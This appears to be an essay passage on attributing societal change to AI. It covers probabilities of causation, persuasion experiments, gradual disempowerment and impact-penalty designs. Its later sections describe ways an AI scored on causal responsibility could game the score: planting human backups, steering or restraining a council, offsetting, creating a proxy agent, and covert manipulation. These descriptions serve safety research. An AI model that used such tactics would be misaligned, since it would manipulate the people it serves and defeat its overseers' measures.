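In the council of eleven, we could work out what would have happened without the AI's recommendation because we wrote the equations ourselves. Nobody has such equations for a real country. Saved conversations may show who suggested what, but we have to estimate from data what the country would have done without the suggestions, and the answer is a probability.

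### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity (PN) adapts the but-for test to this situation. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, define it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Let X = 1 if the cause is present and Y = 1 if the outcome occurs, and let Y₀ be the value Y would take if an intervention removed the cause. Then

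PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

We can never observe Y₀ in a case where the cause was present. Two assumptions let us calculate PN anyway:

- Exogeneity: nothing that influences whether the cause is present also influences the outcome in some other way. Cases without the cause then show what would have happened in the others.
- Monotonicity: the cause never prevents the outcome.

Suppose that 30 of 100 towns that took an AI's advice adopted selection by lot, compared with 10 of 100 towns that took no advice. By exogeneity, about 10 of the advised towns would have adopted it anyway. By monotonicity, those 10 are among the 30 that did. The other 20 adopted it only because of the advice, so PN is 20/30, or 2/3. If p₁ and p₀ are the outcome's frequencies with and without the cause,

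PN = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 1/RR,

where RR, the risk ratio, is p₁/p₀. Hannart and colleagues note that civil courts in effect require a PN above 1/2, which by this formula means a risk ratio above 2.

Both assumptions can easily fail in politics. Suppose that 50% of towns in crisis and 10% of calm towns adopt selection by lot, whatever an AI says. If 75% of the towns that consult an AI are in crisis, but only 25% of the others are, 40% of the first group and 20% of the second will adopt it. The formula gives a PN of 1/2, although the advice made no difference. Monotonicity fails if an AI's endorsement dissuades some towns that would otherwise have adopted selection by lot. If the AI persuades five towns and dissuades five others, the total is unchanged and the formula gives 0, although five adoptions depended on the AI. Without monotonicity, 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound on PN.

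### Attributing a heatwave to human emissions

Climate scientists also have only one history to study, so they use computer models to simulate the climate many times with human emissions and many times without them, then compare how often an extreme event occurs. Hannart and colleagues apply the formula to the European heatwave of 2003, which they define as a summer more than 1.6°C warmer than normal. They put the frequency of such a summer at once in 125 years with human emissions and once in 1,250 years without them. The risk ratio is 10, so PN is 0.9.

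The two assumptions are reasonable here. The modellers set the emissions as an input, so the simulated weather can't influence them, and it is hard to see how emissions would prevent a heatwave. The frequencies are much less certain. Estimates ranged from once every 100 to 1,000 years with emissions and from once every 350 to 2,500 years without them, and Hannart and colleagues picked one value from each range for illustration.

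They also calculate the probability of sufficiency (PS), which is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where neither occurred. Under the same assumptions, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which gives 0.0072 for the heatwave. Emissions were very probably necessary for the heatwave but far from enough to guarantee one in a given year. Similarly, if someone fires a gun in a deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away, the shot was necessary for the injury, though such a shot would almost always miss. Hannart and colleagues argue that a judge assigning responsibility needs PN, while a planner also needs PS. By this reasoning, a country investigating an AI's past advice needs PN, and one deciding whether to let an AI advise its parliament needs both.

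The answer also depends on how we define the event. If we ask about at least one such heatwave in 200 years, instead of one in 2003, and assume the yearly chances stay constant, the probability is about 0.14 without emissions and 0.80 with them. PN and PS are then both about 0.8. Over a long enough period, a heatwave would be nearly certain in either world, and PN would fall towards 0. Similarly, if an AI brings forward a reform that people would have made later this century anyway, it could be a necessary cause of the reform passing in 2030, but not of it passing this century.

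Social change is harder to attribute because no simulator of a society is as well tested as a climate model. Comparing countries is a poor substitute because countries rarely replace their constitutions, they copy one another, and many of them use the same few AI systems. Governments also decide when to ask for AI advice, so the advice isn't exogenous.

### A referendum won 51–49

Suppose that a country votes 51–49 to adopt selection by lot. Without AI persuasion, three of every 100 voters would have voted no instead of yes, and nobody would have switched the other way, so the plan would have lost 48–52.

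Of the 51 winning votes, 48 would have been cast without the AI, so PN for a randomly chosen yes vote is 1 − 48/51, or about 0.06. PN for the result is 1. Any yes voter who says that the AI didn't change her vote is probably right, but she would be wrong to say that her side would have won without it.

The two verdicts can also differ in the opposite direction:

| Result | Points added by AI | Yes votes that depended on the AI | Did the result depend on the AI? |
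|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 3 | 6% | Yes |
| 60–40 | 3 | 5% | No |
| 75–25 | 20 | 27% | No |

In the last row, the AI changed more than a quarter of the winning votes but wasn't a but-for cause of the victory. Whether the AI was a but-for cause matters more if we care about which constitution people end up with, but the 75–25 vote is more worrying if we care about whether people are forming their own opinions.

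A PN of 1 doesn't make the AI the only cause of the 51–49 result. A television debate that added two points would also have a PN of 1, and so would the citizens' campaign if it added more than one point. Even this limited conclusion about the AI requires finding out how many points it added.

### What persuasion experiments measure

Experiments that assign people to conversations at random make the cause exogenous. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. On average, the models raised agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would raise it by 15.9 points. A month after one of the experiments, 36%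 to 42% of the original effect remained.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned Americans to an AI that supported Kamala Harris or one that supported Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris AI raised the share who said they would vote for Harris by 3.1 points compared with the pro-Trump AI, and the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 2.2 points compared with the pro-Harris AI. These figures measure the effect of which side the AI took, so they don't show how people would have voted without any AI. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports larger effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, with support shifting by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale.

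A third contrast is with a human persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that elite debaters, at least semifinalists in a major international competition, moved opinions by 8.3 points and that AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only matched debaters who had practised against it. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. By the formula, if an AI converted someone, the probability that a human would have failed to do so is at least 0.29 (1 − 34/48) for the most successful human group and 0.5 (1 − 24/48) for the least successful. A campaign without AI could still have done much worse than one with it, because it couldn't send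 an elite debater to every voter.

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that gained the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. In the referendum, if the AI had added its three points by getting existing supporters to vote, the result would still depend on the AI, but the extra votes would express opinions those people already held.

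All these experiments paid people to have political conversations they might otherwise have avoided. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some participants, it secretly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after one openly persuasive conversation. In a ballot on basic income, the covert campaign would have changed the vote by 1 point and the open conversation by 21.

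The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. Those who did encounter it still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation.

These figures show how hard it would be to determine whether the AI decided the referendum. It would have changed the 51–49 result only if it had added more than one point to the winning side's share. The estimate for the covert campaign is 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so we can't tell from it whether a campaign of that strength would have decided the vote. The experiment compared a chatbot that had secret instructions with the same chatbot without them, so it could detect the effect of the instructions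 but not any influence the two versions shared.

Investigators have one advantage over historians of earlier campaigns because they can run the AI again. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations under the covert instructions to see how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. An auditor with access to an old model could also find out what it would have told voters under other instructions, but would still have to estimate how the voters would have responded.

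### Changes in speech and in jobs

For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions and tested whether word use departed from its earlier trend when ChatGPT was released. After the release, speakers increasingly used words characteristic of ChatGPT, such as "delve". This population-level trend can't show whether a given speaker learned the word from a chatbot, picked it up from a colleague or read out a script that an AI had drafted.

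As in the referendum, the verdict on an individual case can differ from the verdict on the group. If a word became 50% more common because of AI, PN for any one use of it would be 1 − 1/1.5, or 1/3. Any given use would probably have happened without AI, even though AI caused the whole increase.

Studies of young workers in 2026 seem to conflict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a Head Topics report, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth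 hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The studies' findings may differ partly because they measured different things. A firm can stop offering permanent contracts to graduates long before its total workforce shrinks. Comparing exposed with less exposed jobs shows whether young people are doing worse where AI can do more of the work, but it doesn't show how many jobs would exist without AI, because people who can't find work in one occupation may compete for jobs in another. The Canadian pattern could also have a common cause, such as a weak economy. None of these comparisons can show that a particular graduate would have had a job without AI.

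Even a clear effect on employment would be hard to classify as human-initiated or AI-caused. Each manager may have good reasons for using AI instead of hiring a graduate, but no manager decides how many graduates the country employs.

### A loss of influence that nobody chose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such decisions could add up to a permanent loss of human control over society. People now influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI could do most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to respond to what people want. Those that kept humans in charge might lose out to faster or cheaper competitors. This could happen even if no AI sought power and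 every AI did what its users asked.

Kulveit and colleagues don't expect one institution to rescue the others reliably. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs. This protects their incomes but also makes them dependent on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence the government.

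In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include feedback that strengthens a trend but omit feedback that opposes it. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries with different institutions to take different paths, rather than all losing control in the same way.

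The objection makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but it doesn't exclude one. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, though mainly to argue that governments could use AI to predict and suppress it. Nobody yet knows which kind of feedback would be stronger.

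Resistance to AI is hard to classify as human-initiated or AI-caused. A law banning AI from government would not have passed if AI didn't exist, so AI is a but-for cause of it, yet the law is a clear example of people choosing their own future. Jedlička adds that people may act because they expect a powerful AI that doesn't exist yet. Their expectation would then be the cause of their action, since an AI can't cause anything before it exists.

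### Can we find a cumulative change one event at a time?

Suppose a country has 100 public agencies, and its parliament can take their work back from AI only while at least 60 still have staff who know how to do it. Over fifteen years, 70 agencies hand their work to AI, each with good reasons and a minister's approval. Only 30 then have staff who could do the work, so parliament can no longer reverse the change.

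A test that examined these decisions one by one would probably record 70 human-initiated changes. None of the 70 is a but-for cause of the loss of reversibility, because if one agency had kept its staff, parliament would still be 29 agencies short. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, any 30 of the decisions together are a cause, so each decision is part of one and has a degree of responsibility of 1/30. But we would calculate that only if we had already thought of the loss of reversibility as an outcome, and a list of 70 decisions about agencies doesn't include it.

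Climate science suggests a better approach. Scientists ask what the climate would have been without human emissions as a whole. They do not try to attribute the 2003 heatwave to a single car journey, since no single journey was necessary for it. *Probabilities of Causation of Climate Changes* (Hannart and Naveau, 2018) extends the method from single events to changes observed over decades. We could similarly treat the total number of adoptions as the cause and parliament's ability to reverse them as the outcome. If no agency had adopted AI, parliament would have kept that ability, so the adoptions together were necessary for parliament to lose it.

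This finds the change, but neither "human-initiated" nor "AI-caused" describes it well. People made every decision, so it is misleading to say that an AI caused the result, but nobody chose that result. To prevent such changes, a country would have to monitor the total as well as each new decision.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators to watch, including the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They admit that there is often no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people. The agencies could run a direct test by turning off the AI for a week to see whether the staff can still do the work. A government would learn more from repeating this test every year than from asking whether each new contract was voluntary.

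### When people and AI influence each other

An acyclic model can represent feedback between an AI and the public one year at a time. Suppose that 40% of a country supports selection by lot. Each year, an AI adopts a position two points more favourable than current public opinion, and the public then moves halfway towards it. Support rises by one point a year and reaches 60% after twenty years. In any given year, the AI seems to reflect public opinion, since its position is never more than two points away.

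If the AI had said nothing in one of those years, support would have ended at 59%, so no single year's advice is a but-for cause of the eventual majority. The AI's constant two-point lean is a but-for cause, because without it support would have stayed at 40%. The effect of the early advice also persists, because the AI bases each new position on opinions it has already helped to change. After twenty years, most of the apparent agreement between the public and the AI could be a result of the AI's earlier influence.

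We can calculate this only because we know the equations and have a figure for every year. If a survey measured opinion only once a decade, people and the AI would have influenced each other many times between surveys. A model with one variable for each would then need arrows in both directions, and it may not give a single answer. For example, suppose people support a plan exactly when the AI does, and vice versa. The equations hold whether both support the plan or neither does. To know which would happen without some earlier piece of advice, we need the order of events, which the model leaves out.

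Feedback undermines the formula for PN as well. If an AI's advice follows public opinion, it isn't exogenous, and the AI will tend to favour a reform in places where people already wanted it. If some people react against the advice, as Jedlička expects, monotonicity fails too.

A developer could break the loop by giving randomly chosen regions an AI whose political answers don't change with public opinion, then comparing those regions with the rest of the country. This would work for a few months but not for twenty years, because people would move between regions, read the same news and elect the same national parliament, so the AI in one region would influence people in all the others.

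## What an AI would do if scored on its causal share

Measuring an AI's influence on a whole society is so difficult that a developer might prefer to build an AI that keeps its influence small. The developer could subtract a penalty from the AI's reward for every change the AI causes, but not for changes that people cause. The AI would then apply the causal test to its own plans, and it would get more reward by exploiting any flaw it found in the test.

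Researchers have recommended that AI systems reason in roughly this way. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) holds that any ethical artificial agent should predict its own responsibility to avoid blame and sanctions. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calculates how agents should act if their goals combine a reward with their share of responsibility, as when drivers weigh a faster journey against responsibility for a collision.

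What the agent does depends on what it is trying not to be responsible for. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) points out that an agent that minimises its expected responsibility for violating a value will do all it can to uphold that value, because it would be responsible if it could have done more. We want this when the value is avoiding collisions, but if the value is keeping humanity's options open, the agent has a reason to block any reform that might close an option, even a reform that most people voted for. The paper lets agents escape responsibility by giving an "excuse" for their strategy, but someone would still have to decide whether respecting a vote is a good enough excuse.

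### Three baselines

The idea of charging an AI only for its own effects comes from research on side effects. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines, each of which counts different things as the agent's doing:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began. Every later change counts, whoever made it.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Any difference from that world counts for as long as it lasts.
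- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Only the effects of that action count.

The starting-state baseline gave an agent an incentive to take a diner's sushi off a conveyor belt. The inaction baseline removes that incentive but creates another. In a second test world, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Once it has its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. An AI that had earned a reward for helping a country pass a reform would likewise have a reason to undermine the reform afterwards. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn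 that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on it.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for each action once, when it acts, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. But the simplest version misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future twice, once with the action and once without it, with the agent doing nothing from then on. The vase breaks only in the simulation with the action, so the agent is penalized. For an AI that influences what schools teach, the simulations would have to run until the pupils were old enough to vote.

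Even this version gives the agent no reason to stop harm it has set in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's online name) gives the example of a car on a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving by default, so hitting a pedestrian further along becomes part of the baseline and the agent has no incentive to brake. Likewise, an AI that had accidentally started a constitutional crisis would have no incentive to help end it.

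*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that offsetting is good when it reverses something done as a means to the task, and bad when it reverses what the task was meant to achieve. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but a robot that saves a vase shouldn't put it back in danger. The paper finds that existing baselines either allowed both kinds of offsetting or prevented both. It also points out that inaction isn't always safe, since a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. An AI that already runs a country's benefit payments would do great harm by stopping.

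Later methods keep the comparison with a baseline but change other parts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent operates, which gives formal guarantees about how often the agent will break its limits. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal that judges an agent's performance against that of an agent that always delegates to a human. Delegation might be a better baseline than silence for an AI adviser, because a council whose AI said nothing would probably consult another AI.

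In reply to a comment, Vika explains that a baseline is there to filter out effects the agent did not cause. A penalty that uses one is therefore a causal test, and its result depends on the alternative chosen for comparison, as the but-for test's does. None of these baselines describes what ought to happen.

### Restraining people or working through them

Unlike a vase, people react to what an agent does, so a developer has to decide whether to penalize the AI for their reactions. Suppose the council asks an AI for a report on corruption. An honest report will lead the council to adopt selection by lot, and without a report, elections will continue. The AI earns 10 points for the report and loses 6 if the reform counts as its doing. It also manages the council's agenda, and keeping the reform off the agenda would take 1 point's worth of effort. Or it could steer the council towards a version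 that requires the new officials to consult the AI, which would earn it 3 extra points.

| What the AI does after submitting the report | Result | Score if it pays for people's reactions | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the council alone | Selection by lot | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 |
| Keeps the reform off the agenda | Elections continue | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Steers the council | Selection by lot, with officials who must consult the AI | 13 − 6 = 7 | 13 |

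The AI's best choice is to interfere with the council whether or not it is penalized for people's reactions. If it is penalized, it does best by restraining the council, because elections then continue as they would have without the report and it avoids the penalty. If it isn't, it does best by steering the council. Researchers call the restraining agent "clingy" and the steering agent "scapegoating". The second term refers to getting people to make changes that the agent would be penalized for making itself.

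A larger penalty makes the first rule worse. If the AI lost more than 10 points for a reform, leaving the council alone would score below zero, and the AI would do better to write no report. Lindner and colleagues expect this problem wherever small actions have large effects. A penalty strong enough to prevent real harm may make the agent refuse to act. The problem is greater for agents that better predict the consequences of their actions, as an AI that advises governments would.

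One reply is that restraining people is itself a large effect. Keeping the reform off the agenda leaves the constitution as it would have been, but it takes an option away from the council. Krakovna and colleagues have a measure that registers lost options, called relative reachability:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach state x from s, and the sum runs over every state x in the set S. Suppose R is 1 for every reachable state and 0 for the rest. If the AI's act cuts the number of reachable constitutions from all 20 to 15, the penalty is 5/20, or 0.25. The formula measures what the agent can reach, so a developer would have to adapt it to measure what the council can reach.

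Suppose a developer did this and set the penalty for restraint at more than 5 points. Under the first rule, restraining the council would then score less than leaving it alone, but steering would still score more than either. For leaving the council alone to score highest, the developer would also have to penalize steering by more than 3 points. This would require a test to distinguish steering from an honest report when the council votes for a reform in both cases, which is the sorting problem again.

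### How an AI could game each test

How an AI could game its score depends on which causal test is used. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two definitions of harm. A decision harms someone in the counterfactual sense if she would have been better off without it, and in the causal sense if it is a cause of harm to her. The two definitions can give different results when a backup cause would have produced the same harm anyway, and an AI can create such backups.

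Suppose an AI is penalized for a societal change only if one of its acts is a but-for cause of that change. It could encourage a human commission to draft a plan for selection by lot and then publish the same plan first. If it had not encouraged the commission, it would still have published the plan itself, and if it had not published, the commission would have. Neither act is a but-for cause of the reform, so the AI is not penalized, even though the reform would not have happened if it had done neither. All three Halpern–Pearl definitions count the AI's publication as a cause, as in case (b), but only if the model has a variable for whether the commission publishes, so the AI would have a reason to favour a model without that variable.

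The modified definition leaves other loopholes. If the AI publishes on the same day as the commission, its act is only part of a cause, so a penalty on complete causes alone wouldn't apply to it. An AI could also get a person to act first and then copy that person. Under the modified definition, a follower's act, like the gang members' shots, isn't even part of a cause. The original and updated definitions close both loopholes.

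An AI penalized in proportion to its degree of responsibility can reduce its score by adding backups. If it encourages nine commissions to keep drafts ready, its score for publishing first can fall from 1 to 1/10, depending on how we count the changes. It could also win over four more members of the council of eleven in earlier conversations. If the model treats all eight supporters' views as settled, the AI's score for its formal recommendation is 1/4 instead of 1.

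The Halpern–Pearl definitions determine whether an act is a cause but not how many backups there are, so they don't block either of these tricks. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't count an agent's own further attempts, but that doesn't help here because the backups are other people. Using the degree of blame instead would give the AI a reason not to predict the effects of its actions.

These tricks would affect society as well as distort the score. An AI that is penalized less when people are ready to do the same thing without it has a reason to spread its own plans as widely as possible. A country with ten groups ready to propose the same constitution may seem to have plenty of independent political activity, even if all ten got the idea from one AI.

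The third test exempts any change that people freely choose, because their choice breaks the causal chain. This rewards an AI for steering people's choices, for example by listing its favourite reform with two weak alternatives and letting the council vote. The Halpern–Pearl definitions remove this incentive because they don't exempt human choices, but for the same reason they can count honest advice as a cause. An AI penalised for every change they attribute to it would have a reason to restrain the council, as it would under the first rule in the table.

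*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that leading models responded to incentives built into the structure of bargaining and committee tasks, but that stating an incentive in a prompt was not enough. Telling an AI that it will be penalized for its causal share may therefore change its behavior little, while training it on the score could change it a lot. Some evidence also suggests that objectives can make influence harder to see. When *CogManip* (2026) gave models goals such as steering users to a particular option or making them more dependent, one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, seemed to move from explicit manipulation towards more covert emotional control.

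### Removing the incentive to influence

A developer could instead try to ensure that the AI gains nothing by influencing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this for "delicate state", the parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. People's political beliefs might be an example. An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises U(a, Z_a), where U is its reward and Z_a is the value the delicate variable takes after that action. A path-specific objective replaces this with U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the value the variable would have had after a default action ā. The agent then gets no reward for anything it achieves by changing Z.

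They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

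For the council, the protected variable could be what the members want. The AI would then earn points for serving the wants they would have had without its influence. If it could steer the council only by changing what the members want, steering would lose its 3 extra points under the second rule. Steering and leaving the council alone would both score 10, so the AI would have no reason to steer. It might still exploit changes that another company's AI had made to the members' wants, just as the agent takes the short path when it finds the person in the river.

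This approach can't protect everything that an AI might manipulate. An adviser is supposed to change what people believe, and can do so by informing or deceiving them. If the developer protected the members' beliefs, the AI would get no credit for informing them either.

Removing an AI's incentive to influence people also doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics. An AI adviser could therefore change a country's politics just by giving useful advice.

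The method is safe only if the protected variable is stable, meaning that the agent's unintentional influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many directions and can think critically about them. The eight-week experiment in which a covertly persuasive chatbot barely moved opinions gives this some support. But if most people in a country consulted the same AI for decades, they wouldn't hear arguments from many directions. A developer would also need further assumptions or a simulator of the society, because experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects that extend beyond one step.

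### Measuring power instead of responsibility

Alex Turner, who described the dilemma between clinging and scapegoating, came to think that responsibility is the wrong idea for measuring impact. He thinks an event has an impact on us if it changes our ability to achieve our goals. His measure, attainable utility, uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for ours. It takes a set of possible goals, calculates how well the agent could achieve each after an action and after doing nothing, and penalizes the average difference. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggests that the simplest workable design might just keep the AI from gaining much power.

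This gives a sensible ranking in the council example without deciding who caused the reform. Officials who had to consult the AI would help it achieve almost any goal, so steering would carry a large penalty. An honest report would probably give the AI little new power. If the penalty for steering were more than 3 points and the other two choices carried none, leaving the council alone would score 10, restraining it would score 9, and steering it would score less than 10.

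However, an AI can cause a change without gaining power. If it persuaded a country to abolish elections and then shut itself down, it would have caused the reform, but its abilities would not have grown. Turner grants that some effects, such as broken vases on the other side of the planet, are too distant from an agent to change its options. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could evade the measure by building a second agent and letting it gain the power instead. Attainable utility addresses the danger of an AI taking control, which may well be the more urgent problem, but it doesn't distinguish human-initiated changes from AI-caused ones.

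### Attribution as an audit

Causal scores may be more useful in outside audits than in an AI's objective. An auditor can apply several tests to the same reform, ask who encouraged the backups, and investigate when the tests disagree. To get a good result, an AI would have to satisfy all the tests at once, without knowing which variables the auditor would use.

The auditor would still need to make some choices before seeing the verdict. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risks of an AI's actions, compares each action with a default that a contract fixes in advance. The company operating the AI therefore can't wait to see the price and then pick the default that makes the AI's effect look smallest. A government could similarly commit to a contrast before a constitutional debate begins, and keep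 the rest of the causal model hidden from the AI.

An experiment with AI programmers shows that giving agents information about their effects can work differently from penalising them. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents could grant other agents favours that risked breaking an absent team's work. A penalty for side effects cut the share of these favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experiment also tested feedback about errors, and one version used counterfactual tests to identify the exact code responsible. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so, though feedback on a constitution would come far more slowly.

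An audit can also become an objective that models are selected to meet. If a developer withdraws every model that an auditor blames for a societal change and builds on the rest, the remaining models will be those that score well, whether because they have less influence or because they hide it better. To limit this, auditors could exclude some tests from all training decisions and use them only to check whether the other scores still measure influence.

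Anthropic's guidance for Claude uses attribution in a third way, as one consideration among many. Under the guidance, Claude should weigh the "counterfactual impact" of helping with something harmful, which is lower if the information is freely available, and whether it would be the proximate cause of the harm. But Claude should also see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally needed, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. One soldier's refusal may not change the outcome, so in this case Claude can't excuse helping on the grounds that someone else would have done it. The guidance also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about. An AI can't pass that test by arranging a backup that would have produced the same result, but the test depends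 on the AI applying it honestly.
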